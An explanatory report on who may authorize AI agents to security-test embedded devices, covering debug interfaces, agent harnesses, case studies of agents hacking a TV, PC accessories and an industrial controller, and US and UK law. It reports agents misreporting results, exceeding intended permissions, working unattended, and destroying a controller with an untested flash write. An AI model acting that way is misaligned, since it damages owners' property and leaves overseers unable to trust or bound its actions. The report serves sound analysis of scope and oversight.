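# Authorization and scope for AI agents that test physical and embedded devices

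## Devices, agents and security tests

An embedded device is a product with a small computer inside that serves one purpose, such as a camera, a door lock, a television or a factory controller. Manufacturers hire security testers to attack these products and find weaknesses before someone uses them against customers. AI agents now do part of this work. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by issuing commands through tools and reading the results. With the right tools, it can read a device's software, communicate with its circuit board over a cable and install new software on the device. A human tester usually knows who signed the contract and which device on the bench is the sample, but an agent has only its instructions and whatever its tools return. With only this information, it can be difficult for the agent to tell whether it has permission, stay within what the permission covers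 and avoid irreversible damage.

### The parts of a device

The computer in a small product is usually a microcontroller. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025), a study of a yearly competition in securing such chips, defines a microcontroller as a compact circuit for control tasks that combines a processor core, memory and interfaces to other parts. The software that runs the device, called firmware, is normally stored in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and can be rewritten by the device during an update. Microcontrollers normally lack a memory management unit, the circuit that keeps programs on a laptop out of each other's memory, so a mistaken write can more easily affect the rest of the system.

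When a device powers on, a short program called the bootloader runs first and starts the main firmware. On a device with secure boot, the early boot code also checks that the firmware carries the maker's digital signature. The settings for that check are often stored in one-time-programmable memory, whose bits can be changed once and never changed back. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) reports that on the RP2350 microcontroller, this memory holds the boot keys, the access policies and a record of the chip's stage between factory and customer. The hardware reads some of these bits before any software runs, including those that turn secure boot on and debug access off.

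Most consumer devices also have a radio, and the product usually includes parts outside the device itself. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the other common parts: a gateway that passes data between networks, a companion app on a phone, and a backend, typically a cloud service. A part belongs to the product if the product would stop working without it. *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), a European standard from ETSI, gives the example of a resident who controls a smart lock at home remotely through a cloud service.

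"Test the lock" is therefore a vague order. OWASP's *IoT Security Testing Guide*, from a non-profit group that publishes testing methods, sorts its test cases into eight groups:

- processing units
- memory
- firmware, with its update mechanism
- data exchange services
- internal interfaces
- physical interfaces
- wireless interfaces
- user interfaces

SRLabs' *Device Testing*, a security laboratory's description of its own service, also includes the client's cloud. These parts may have different owners, which affects who may permit the test.

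### What a debug interface gives

A debug interface is a connection on the circuit board through which engineers watch or control the chip. ETSI defines it as an interface that the manufacturer uses during development or to diagnose faults, and that consumers are not meant to use. UART is a serial line that often carries a device's startup messages as text, and on some devices it also offers a console that accepts commands. JTAG and SWD connect to the processor itself. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, reports that a debugger with unrestricted access can halt the processor, run the program one step at a time and read the regions of memory that the chip permits.

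AppSec Labs' *Exposed Debugging Interfaces Security Testing for Embedded & Mobile Devices*, a testing firm's catalogue, adds that a live interface of this kind may also let someone write to memory and extract the whole firmware. The firm calls such ports a path that "bypasses every control the running software would otherwise apply". For example, a login screen does little to protect a device from someone who can stop its processor.

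Rapid7's *Security Impact of Easily Accessible UART on IoT Technology* describes a researcher at that security company opening devices the company owned. A majority had a working UART, and every one of those gave the researcher full control of the device and a copy of its firmware. On three of six recent devices, the console required no password, a rate the researcher thought unusually high. The sample was small and came from one researcher, and practice has changed since. ETSI now requires makers to disable debug interfaces or protect them with proper access control, and some chips let the maker disable the interface permanently. A tester can expect to find both open and locked interfaces.

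A device's interface may allow actions that a careful tester would avoid. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) records how human researchers collected firmware from three drone models with tools including a debug probe and a serial console. Where a console was available, they avoided any command that could change the firmware. This restraint came from the researchers and their study plan, so an agent with the same access would need to get it from its instructions or its own judgment.

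### How a command travels from model to chip

A language model on its own only produces output. It cannot open a serial port. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools, passes on its commands and can block them. The company Modular, which publishes a handbook on running AI models, describes a loop in which the harness shows the model which tools exist, executes approved actions, returns the results, and then prompts the model again or stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together. The same model with a different harness can reach different devices and is subject to different checks.

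The whole path is visible in an experiment by Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *LoopHIL*, who gave agents control of a bench of radio equipment. The agents had to build working wireless links between a transmitter, a small tag with its own microcontroller, and a receiver. In outline, a command went like this:

1. The model writes firmware for the tag and then a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its settings.
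2. Code outside the model works out what the request would do, for example how strongly and on which frequency the radio would transmit, and compares that with fixed limits. A refused command goes back to the model as an error.
3. If the request passes, the tool looks up in a configuration file which device on the bench it should use.
4. The tool compiles the firmware and sends it down the cable, and the chip's flash memory takes the new contents.
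5. Measurements or error messages return to the model as text, and the model chooses its next command.

The agent could not edit the limits. It could run its own analysis scripts, but only in a closed environment without USB, serial ports or network access, so every action on a device had to go through the tools.

Shah and colleagues compared this arrangement with a looser one, in which the same six models worked in their vendors' ordinary coding agents, with a command line and the hardware attached, but without the LoopHIL tools or their built-in limits. The models completed 79% of runs through LoopHIL and 54% with the command line. This difference doesn't show that the limits helped, because LoopHIL also supplied expert notes and better measurements. But it is evidence that an agent can do useful work on a bench without unrestricted access to it.

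The experiment also shows that an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. In seven of the 24 command-line runs, the agent reported results that an independent check against the hardware did not support. All seven were runs by the two smallest models. Finding out what a command did to a chip requires checking the chip itself or a log that the model does not write.

Some agents work only on simulated devices. In *EmbedGym* (2026), coding agents write and debug firmware on emulators, which are programs that imitate a chip, with 41 simulated peripherals and virtual Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections. Its benchmark has 598 tasks. Emulators are good for practice because a ruined virtual board can simply be restarted. They do not entirely replace tests on real hardware, where firmware that compiles and loads without errors may still fail.

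### Penetration tests and permission

A penetration test is a security test in which testers imitate real attackers to find ways around a system's protections. This definition comes from *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST wrote for US federal agencies but anyone may use. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in a passage quoted by Pivot Point Security (2018), extends such tests to hardware and firmware.

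Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any testing begins, the parties set the rules and goals, and management gives final written approval. In discovery, the testers gather information and look for likely weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit these weaknesses, and they often return to discovery because of what they find.

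A security tester does much of the same work as an attacker, with the same tools, and may well leave with the same data. The difference is authorization, meaning permission for stated acts on stated targets, given by someone entitled to give it. Nexus SecOps' *Penetration Testing Methodology*, an online training text, says that a tester without authorization would break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in Britain. It also calls for a letter from the target's owner, since the client who orders the test may be someone else.

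Written permission is useful beyond a defence in court because other people can check it and it establishes who has accepted the risk. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that security guards know how to verify a tester's activity, through a contact person or a document. A guard would struggle to verify a spoken agreement made elsewhere. Systems may also break during a penetration test, and although experienced testers can reduce that risk, "it can never be fully eliminated". AppSec Labs asks its clients for written authorization and for a device that the testers may open and, if necessary, destroy.

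The scope of the permission is the set of targets and acts it allows, and the times and conditions under which it allows them. Testers and client usually set the scope before the work starts, in a written agreement called the rules of engagement. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a guide by practitioners in the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, describes scoping as one of the most important and most overlooked parts of a test.

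### Where a device differs from a website

A tester who attacks a website usually receives a domain name or a list of network addresses, and an agent can check each command against it before sending the command. On a bench, the agent may see only a serial port, under a name that the computer assigned when somebody plugged in an adapter. That name identifies the adapter but not the device it is connected to. If a colleague moves the cable to a different board, the agent's next command can be identical to the last one but reach a different device. In LoopHIL, the configuration file determines which device a tool is linked to, so the file has to match the bench. Wireless devices can also be mistaken for one another. Scarfone and colleagues warn organizations against accidentally scanning a neighbour's wireless devices and tell them to establish a device's physical location before probing it,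 but an agent cannot walk over to check.

It is also easy to mistake holding a device for having permission to test it, because a camera on the table doesn't remind the tester that it may belong to someone else, as a web server in another building does. ETSI distinguishes a device's user from its owner. In its example of a rented flat, a tenant who performs a factory reset may disable the product, to the detriment of the landlord and the next tenant. Similarly, an agent that finds a board already wired to its tools may infer that somebody wanted it tested. That may be true, but the wiring alone doesn't establish who authorized the testing or which acts they allowed.

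A website's operator can often undo a tester's mistake by restoring a backup, and a cautious client gives testers a copy of the live system to work on. A device may allow neither, because a fuse bit changes only once and an interrupted write can leave a product unable to start. This is presumably why AppSec Labs lists "authorisation for irreversible work", along with the debug probe, among the prerequisites for testing JTAG and SWD.

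The device may also be connected to systems that the testers don't own. ETSI notes that the cloud services behind consumer products are typically under the manufacturer's control or influence, and that the user does not typically operate them. Owning a lock does not by itself give a person the right to attack the server it connects to, which other customers also use. One fault that SRLabs finds is a key shared across every unit of a product, so opening one sample can expose all the others. NIST defines these products partly by their ability to sense or change something physical, and a wrong command to a factory controller can move a machine while someone is standing next to it.

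### The lock example

In a hypothetical case, a company that makes smart door locks hires a tester, who uses an agent. The agent has a debug probe for JTAG or SWD and a serial adapter for the UART. Three labeled sample locks are on the bench, and the company has opened one test account on its cloud service. A fourth, identical lock is in daily use on the office door and shares a network with the samples.

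The equipment is ordinary for this kind of work. When Rapid7 (2017) tests connected products, it starts by setting up the product as a customer would. It prefers two separate set-ups, so that testers can try to reach one account from the other and compare an altered device with a normal one. The lock tester has spare locks for the comparison but only one account. An agent would need a second account to try the attack between accounts, and the other accounts on the maker's cloud may belong to customers.

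Because the labels are stickers, they help a person at the bench far more than an agent that receives text from a serial port. Four locks of the same model may respond in much the same way on the network, and if the agent sends an unlock command to the wrong one, it opens the office door.

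## What AI agents have done to real devices

In 2026, security researchers published accounts of AI agents breaking into a television, several computer accessories and an industrial controller. The researchers connected the devices to coding agents, the same products that programmers use to write software. The accounts are uneven, but most describe what the agent was asked to do, how much people helped and what went wrong.

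Agents can do much of this work without a device. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a group of cooperating agents firmware files from a public dataset. The agents reported 1,802 weaknesses, and about 71% of their reports were correct. The security firm Bishop Fox gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a one-line instruction to decrypt the firmware of a SonicWall network appliance. With occasional human input, the model repeated work that a senior researcher had done by hand. A mistake in this kind of analysis wastes time but can't damage a device, because the agent only has a copy of the software. An agent with a live device can test its conclusions, but it could damage the device by acting on a wrong one.

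### The Samsung television

In April 2026 the security firm Calif described how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took full control of a Samsung television. OpenAI was a partner in the research. Phan (2026) explains in *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* that before the agent started, the researchers had broken into the television's web browser and could run commands with the browser's limited rights. The agent then had to gain access to root, the account with full rights over the system.

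The researchers also supplied the source code Samsung had released for this firmware family, a separate control computer on which the agent could build programs, and a helper for running those programs on the television. They told the agent its starting account and the television's operating system version, but not where to look for a weakness. Codex found one in a driver, the software that lets an operating system use a piece of hardware, then wrote code to exploit it and gained root access.

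Phan reproduces excerpts from the agent's prompts. The first instruction was to find a weakness in "this TV" that would lead to root, with the route deliberately left open. The second was to check thoroughly that any weakness the agent proposed existed on the live device and could be reached from the browser. The excerpts include no limits on what the agent could do to the television, though the full prompts may have included some. Phan doesn't say who owned the television and mentions no agreement with Samsung.

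Before the agent touched any memory that mattered, it was careful to test reading and writing on a small area that it had reason to consider safe. The final attack changed only the television's working memory, which a restart clears.

The researchers watched the session closely. Phan writes that the agent would have gone off track without immediate correction, and that the work could not have succeeded without this back-and-forth. In one message he quotes, a researcher tells the agent that the network address it has in mind belongs to the machine running the control session, not to the television. In another, a researcher asks the agent what it has done, because the television has frozen. Phan does not explain what caused the freeze or what the agent did, if anything, to the control computer. The television seems to have recovered. According to a joking disclaimer, there was no serious harm,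 only repeated reboots.

The agent's confusion of the two machines is understandable, because its commands reached the television through the control computer and the results came back as text in log files. In the lock example, an agent could just as easily confuse the tester's laptop with the lock. The mistake did little harm here because a researcher noticed it and the control computer was part of the experiment.

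In another of the quoted messages, the researcher complains, with some swearing, that the agent has asked them to carry out steps by hand that are its own job. Handing work back is a nuisance in a session like this one, but it would be valuable just before a step that could destroy the device. Users who train themselves and their agents out of the habit may lose that safeguard.

### Five peripherals on one desk

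The clearest example of an owner setting a limit comes from August 2026. In *Everything I own, owned*, a security engineer describes using Claude Opus 5 on five accessories within arm's reach. The engineer works for Amazon, according to TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus*, but did this in the evenings on personal equipment.

For each device, the engineer collected the firmware and the maker's update program where available, connected the device and told the agent to document the firmware, work out how updates were protected, build a replacement for the update program and look for hidden functions. The usual opening instruction also allowed the agent to interact with the attached device "in non-mutating ways", meaning without changing it.

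The five devices together took about 13 hours of agent work and 98 prompts over two weeks. The engineer took these figures from the session records and left out long idle periods.

| Device | Agent work | Prompts | Did anyone install altered firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | Yes, at the owner's request |
| ASUS monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | No, the owner held back |
| Shure microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | Not stated |
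| Elgato video capture dongle | 1.5 hours | 10 | Not stated |
| Elgato key light | 2.4 hours | 10 | Yes, in the owner's test |

The agent found that the webcam would accept altered firmware, and at the engineer's request it built a tool that kept the green recording light off. A quick test confirmed that the camera could still record. In the microphone, the agent found a hidden set of commands that could, among other things, make the mute light show the wrong state. The key light was the only device that checked for the maker's signature on an update. The engineer asked the agent to look for a way around that check. The agent found one, and the engineer confirmed that it worked by installing firmware with a changed device name.

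The owner asked for these changes later and was entitled to change the terms, so they don't show that the agent broke the opening rule. They show that permission can grow during a session, one message at a time, until an agent that started with read-only access is replacing firmware. The agent, or a person checking its work, then has to know which message sets the current permissions for each device. Permission to alter the webcam, for example, did not extend to the monitor. The engineer had not yet dared to install modified firmware on the monitor because it was expensive.

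The opening rule was also less clear than it looks. A restart, a temporary setting or a switch into update mode falls somewhere between reading a version number, which changes nothing important, and installing firmware, which obviously does change something important. One of the goals was to build a working update program, and the most direct way to test one is to install something with it.

This matters most for the video capture dongle. The engineer started that run before going to bed and woke up to a full analysis and a "functioning" firmware updater. The published account doesn't explain how the agent or the engineer established that the updater worked. If the agent tested it overnight by installing firmware, it changed the device while nobody was watching. If it checked only the parts that read from the device, it kept to the rule. A log of the commands sent to the dongle would show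 which it did.

The prompt counts are also weak evidence of supervision, because they include one-word messages telling the agent to carry on. On the key light, where the agent defeated a signature check, it received only about one prompt every 15 minutes. The engineer describes no check outside the model that could have blocked a write, so the limit appears to have existed only as a sentence in the prompt.

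The agent also downloaded the microphone's firmware from the maker's update server, which it found after installing the maker's Windows software. This was probably harmless, since any customer's computer does something similar when it updates a microphone. Still, the instruction about the attached device did not cover the maker's server.

The engineer reports no broken devices. The engineer shared the findings with the vendors and published scripts and documentation for each device. The engineer also briefly mentions two more successes, on a commercial Dell display and an Eaton backup power supply, but doesn't say who owned these devices or what the agent was told.

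### The WAGO controller

An experiment by the security company Forescout ended with a ruined device. Its researchers already had an exploit (code that uses a weakness to break in) for one model of WAGO programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that operates machinery. They wanted to know whether Claude could adapt the exploit to a similar model.

The agent started with the existing exploit, the second model's firmware and the network address of a physical controller. It had analysis tools and a command line, and it could send its attempts straight to the controller. It had no source code or debugger connection.

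Human help was substantial throughout:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first identified a possible flaw that was different from the one the researchers had in mind. They set it aside and started a new session with a more specific prompt.
2. One session traced the wrong part of the firmware and produced an exploit that did not work. Its notes helped a later session, and a researcher steered the analysis away from dead ends.
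3. The agent managed to crash the controller, but its attempts to run code on it failed. Several sessions filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, before anyone found the cause.
4. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 with a larger context window, pointed it to the place in the firmware where the weakness lay, and examined individual functions together with it.

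Once the agent found why its code was not lasting long enough to run, it produced two working versions within 12 minutes, both of which only made the controller send simple network messages. According to Forescout, this final stage cost $535.74 in model usage and took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time over several days. Those figures exclude the earlier work of confirming the weakness and everything afterwards. Forescout accepts that, for now, the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working.

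In a new session, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to help plan an implant, a program that would stay on the controller and accept commands over the network. The agent wrote and tested increasingly complex programs while it explored the controller's memory. One of them wrote to an area connected to the flash memory, and the controller never worked again.

Forescout commented that the AI followed the researchers' request and ruined the controller anyway. This seems right, and it makes the case more worrying. Nobody has suggested that the agent attacked the wrong controller or ignored an order. It plainly had permission to run experimental code on this device, but it is much less clear whether that included code that might destroy the device. The published prompts don't cover this, though Forescout printed only the beginning of the prompt for that last session, and the rest may have set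 a limit.

When the researchers changed models in the earlier stage, they added an instruction to ask for help if the agent was "not certain about a firmware detail". That rule covered gaps in the agent's knowledge of the software. A similar rule for writes to memory of unknown purpose might have saved the controller, if the agent had recognized that it was making such a write. A gate could have helped only if it could tell where the code would write, which is difficult when the write happens inside a program already running on the target.

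The controller's earlier behaviour may also have encouraged the wrong expectations. It had crashed repeatedly during development and recovered each time, and the agent had built a test that detected crashes by checking the time since the last restart. An agent or a researcher who has seen many such recoveries could easily assume that the next failure will be recoverable too.

Forescout suggests that debugger access would have made failed attempts easier to diagnose, and that stronger separation inside the controller could have limited the consequences. It also argues that an authorized agent taking a wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate danger than an agent deciding by itself to attack one. This accident is a clear example of an authorized agent taking a wrong action, but one accident can't establish which danger is greater.

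The accident also appears in the OECD's public incident database as *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). The entry's summary is AI-generated and describes the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Less supervision, and less detail

The heavy steering in the WAGO case is not a reliable guide to how much agents need now. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, October 2026) reports on tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory for industrial systems. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

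Forescout set a different problem, low-level code for one closed device, so the two results can't be compared directly. But the Booz Allen models also adapted when something blocked them, which counts as success in a test of attack skills. In a real engagement, the obstacle might be the limit of what the agent is permitted to do, and an agent that tries to get around every obstacle would be dangerous. Booz Allen avoided that risk to other people's equipment by testing in an isolated laboratory.

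A demonstration that Marc Plogas announced for a developer conference in July 2026 is even closer to the lock example. In *Agent Smith Gets Hardware*, Plogas promised agents that would probe the debug interface of a cheap connected device, extract secrets from its firmware and intercept its cloud traffic with "zero human intervention". This description was written before the talk, so it is evidence of what Plogas planned, not of what the agents achieved. It also omits who would authorize the part that involves the cloud service.

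*ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026), a more formal proposal from the University of Calabria, describes a multi-agent system for penetration testing of connected devices. One agent collects public information about the devices, another plans the attack, and specialist agents carry out the steps. The system has no published results yet, because the experiments were still under way when the paper appeared. The planned test-bed is a small home network with an internet camera, a smart plug and a gateway, all with known weaknesses.

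ALIoTh is interesting here mainly because its designers wrote down how the planner should weigh risk. At each step it chooses the action with the highest value of

P × I − λ × R

where P is the estimated chance of success, I is the severity of the weakness on the standard CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10, and R is the operational risk, such as the likelihood of disrupting a service. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the planner more cautious.

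A risky action can still score highest. If R is a likelihood, it cannot exceed 1, so an attack with a 50% chance of success, a severity of 9 and a certainty of disruption scores 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 at the most cautious setting. A harmless attack with an 80% chance of success and a severity of 4 scores 3.2, so the planner would choose the disruptive one. The paper doesn't specify how to scale R, and a different scale could reverse this result. But the formula only subtracts a penalty for damage, which a sufficiently valuable attack can outweigh, and it has no term for permission.

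The design therefore depends on its other safeguards. The system must consult a person before high-impact operations, such as firmware modification, and when the planner can't find a safe next step. A separate kill-switch is supposed to halt potentially disruptive techniques before they run. These measures are sensible, but the paper doesn't explain who decides which actions are high-impact, or what happens when a seemingly minor command turns out to change the firmware.

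Pironti and colleagues also assume that the client provides a detailed inventory of the devices on the network. The inventory is meant to help the agents find relevant weaknesses, though it could also serve as a list of permitted targets. When one path fails, the planner may turn to other devices on the network and use what it has learned so far, including shared passwords. The paper doesn't describe any check that a newly found device is in the inventory, or that the client had the right to list it. Pironti and colleagues plan to measure the time needed to reach various levels of control, the amount of text the models process and the rate of successful attacks. A run could therefore score well even if it took over a device the client had no right to have tested, such as a neighbour's camera.

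Physical attacks on the chip itself are a partial exception to the turn towards language-model agents. Fault injection means briefly disturbing a chip, for example through its power supply, so that it makes a mistake that an attacker can use. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for effective disturbances and found one in every test on three boards of the same model. Its system used specialized search algorithms to choose each attempt, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. Unlike in most of the agent cases, the algorithms searched within fixed bounds on voltage, timing and duration, and the researchers explicitly stated that they owned or controlled every target.

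### The cases compared

| Case | Whose device | Limits in the published instructions | Human help and supervision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung television | Not stated | None in the excerpts | Foothold, source code and tools supplied; frequent correction | Full control; agent confused two machines; television froze |
| Five peripherals | The engineer | No changes to the device at first; later changes on request | Firmware usually supplied; 98 prompts; one run unattended overnight | Hidden functions found on several devices; altered firmware on two; no reported damage |
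| WAGO controller | Not stated; Forescout supplied it | None in the excerpts | Earlier exploit and firmware supplied; extensive steering | Exploit worked; later session destroyed the controller |
| Booz Allen laboratory | Laboratory equipment | Not reported | Not reported | All objectives met; equipment moved |
| ALIoTh | Planned test-bed | Risk penalty, human approval for high-impact acts, kill-switch | Client supplies an inventory | No results yet |

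The first three cases involve seven devices, one of which was destroyed, but these cases are too selective a sample to give a damage rate. People publish when they have something to show and believe their testing was allowed, so most published cases are successes by owners and professional researchers. A tester whose agent broke a client's product may have a contract that forbids talking about it, and someone who attacked a stranger's camera has obvious reasons to keep quiet. Forescout did publish its accident, but as part of a successful break-in, and an agent that only damaged a controller would make a less attractive report.

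The cases also provide almost no evidence about whether agents check for permission. In all three, the person giving the instructions had the device at hand and wanted the agent to attack or examine it. Nobody reports giving the agent a device of doubtful ownership, or placing a forbidden target next to a permitted one to see what it would do. The results could have been the same whether or not the agent considered its authority.

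We can't tell from the published account whether the agent followed even the one explicit limit, the engineer's rule against changing the device. That would require a complete record of the commands, a record of when each new permission was given, and a decision on whether acts such as a restart count as changes. The researchers chose the messages and screenshots in the television and WAGO accounts to explain how the attack worked. These are good evidence that the reported mistakes happened, but provide little information about how many others a person caught in time or how many nobody noticed.

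## Who can permit a test of a device

Published accounts of these cases rarely explain who had the authority to permit the attack. An agent can check for permission only if it is clear what counts as permission.

### The parts of an authorization

An authorization has five parts:

- a grantor, the person or body that gives it
- the grantor's right to give it
- a target
- the acts that the grantor allows on that target
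- the period in which the grantor allows them

A command needs all five to be authorized. In the lock example, the company is the grantor. It owns the three sample locks, so it can let the tester open them and replace their firmware. If the contract covers only March, a command sent to one of those locks in April is unauthorized. The company may also need its hosting provider's agreement before it can permit an attack on the cloud service's server. XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing*, a guide from a company that sells such tests, warns that an organization may own an application without owning every cloud service the agent can reach.

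The grantor's right to give permission is the hardest part of an authorization to check because it depends on facts outside the document. A letter can name the target, the acts and the dates exactly and still come from someone with no authority over the device. The right must also cover the specific act being permitted. An office manager may be entitled to let a tester photograph the lock on the office door, but not to let the tester erase the lock's memory.

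Several other things can look like authorization:

| What the tester has | Why it looks like permission | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | The device is on the bench, wired to the agent's tools | The owner may have lent it, rented it out or lost it |
| Ownership | An owner can usually permit work on the hardware | The test may reach other people's systems |
| A password that works | The device accepts it | The password's holder may have no right to use it for a test |
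| The user's consent | The user may even have asked for the test | The user may have no right to let anyone alter the device |
| A model provider's approval | The provider allows a customer to use its model for security work | The provider has no rights over the customer's target |

An agent could easily mistake a working password for permission, because its tools report success. If it finds a key in one lock's firmware that opens every lock of that model, finding the key doesn't give it permission to open any of them. A model provider's approval can't replace the consent of the device's owner, even when the provider is a partner in the research, as OpenAI was in the research on the Samsung television. A provider may also refuse to let a customer use its model for a test that the device's owner has properly authorized.

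### The Iowa courthouse

In 2019 the state of Iowa hired the security firm Coalfire to test the physical and network security of its courts. On September 11, officers arrested two Coalfire employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, while they were testing the Dallas County courthouse. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the two were jailed on burglary charges, with bail set at $100,000. The courthouse was a county building, and the state and county disagreed over who could permit a break-in there.

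The client, the state's Judicial Branch, also disputed what it had permitted. It confirmed that it had hired Coalfire to look for weaknesses in its electronic records, but in a statement quoted in SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*, it denied that it had intended "the forced entry into a building". De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) maintain in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that they had authorization for physical testing at five locations. Both the client's right to permit entry to the building and the acts it had allowed were therefore in doubt.

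Prosecutors dropped the charges on January 30, 2020. In *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020), Coalfire accepted that the sheriff, like the firm, had meant to protect the public. The dispute over the arrest continued for years, and in January 2026 De Mercurio and Wynn announced a settlement with the county. They regard it as confirmation that their work was authorized. But a settlement is an agreement between the parties, so other testers can't learn from it whether a state body can permit a break-in at a county building.

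The useful check here would have been to ask the county before the test whether it agreed. Checking for a forged letter would not have helped, because the client was real and had ordered a test. The same problem could arise with a controller that a factory leases from a supplier. The factory's managers may sincerely believe they can permit a test, and an agent that reads their signed letter would find nothing wrong with it.

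### United States law

The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, if the computer is one that the Act protects (official text from govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, including amendments up to 2020). Congress did not define "authorization", but it defined exceeding authorized access as entering a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information that one is not entitled to obtain or alter. A tester has to look elsewhere, for example at contracts and ownership, to find out who is entitled.

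The Act's other definitions are broad enough to include most connected devices. A computer is a high-speed device that processes or stores data, with exceptions such as handheld calculators. The Act protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which probably includes a lock that exchanges messages with a distant server. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so a failed firmware update could easily qualify.

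There are three offences of causing damage:

1. knowingly sending code or a command and, as a result, intentionally causing damage without authorization
2. intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage
3. intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness

The first offence doesn't require unauthorized access, so a tester who has permission to connect to a lock, but not to ruin it, could commit this offence by ruining it on purpose. A first conviction can bring up to ten years in prison if the damage causes one of several listed harms, such as physical injury, interference with medical care or losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Victims of such harms can also sue.

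All these offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and that requirement is hard to apply when an agent chooses the commands. The Act's definition of a person lists individuals, companies, governments and "legal or other" entities. An AI model doesn't obviously fit, so a court would presumably look to the people who ran it. Suppose the lock tester tells an agent to attack a sample lock, but the agent opens the office door instead. The tester did not intend to access the office lock, but may have known that the agent could confuse the two. The Act has no specific rule for this. A victim also could not sue the agent's developer under the Act for careless design, because it excludes claims for negligent design of software.

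XBOW takes the cautious view that going outside the scope may count as unauthorized access, even if the agent does no damage. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance study in which 53% of organizations reported that AI agents exceeded their intended permissions at least occasionally. XBOW sells a product meant to keep agents within scope, and the figure is not specific to security tests, but it suggests that the legal question will come up.

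In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort a device's owner does not qualify.

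The policy makes prosecution less likely but doesn't give anyone permission. It binds only federal prosecutors, so it would not have stopped a county prosecutor from bringing burglary charges in Iowa. It also doesn't affect civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. The department has since archived the announcement and warns that archived content may be outdated, so testers should confirm the policy still applies.

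Under the policy, prosecutors focus on people who had no authorization at all, or who knew that their access was restricted and went further anyway. The department's example is someone with permission to use one email account who reads other users' messages. With an agent, it's unclear whose knowledge counts. The agent may read a notice on a device's console that forbids further access, and carry on without its user seeing it. The user could truthfully deny knowing about the restriction. But if the user gave the agent no limits and never looked at its work, it would be hard to argue that the research was designed to avoid harm.

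Copyright law adds another restriction. Firmware is copyrighted, and US law generally forbids breaking the digital protections that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, a page from TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, reproduces the wording of the exemption for security research. The exemption covers the work if the device was lawfully acquired or if the owner or operator of the computer or network has authorized it. In both cases, good-faith security research must be the only purpose.

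That wording comes from an earlier round, which also required the research to break no other law. Since 2021 the rule has instead included a warning that the exemption is no defence under other laws. The Librarian last renewed the exemption in October 2024, so it is due to expire in October 2027. If an agent breaks the protection on a film service while testing a television, the exemption may not cover that step, even if the user's purpose is honest.

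### British law

Britain's main hacking law, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, comes closer to defining authorization. Under section 17, an act on a computer is authorized only if the person who does it or causes it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide on the act, or has consent from someone who is. This seems to cover a person who sets an agent to work. But the main offences also require the person to know the act is unauthorized, which leads to the same difficulty as in the United States.

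The most serious offence, in section 3ZA, concerns unauthorized acts that cause serious damage or create a significant risk of it. A National Crime Agency official quoted in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) said that recklessness about the damage is enough. That could matter to someone who runs an agent on an industrial network without permission. But by July 2026 only two cases had led to convictions under this section, and neither involved a security test.

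Security researchers have campaigned for years for a legal defence for good-faith work. The government promised one in December 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the King's Speech of May 2026 included the reform in a wider bill. The bill was still to come in summer 2026, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, so researchers still lacked this defence.

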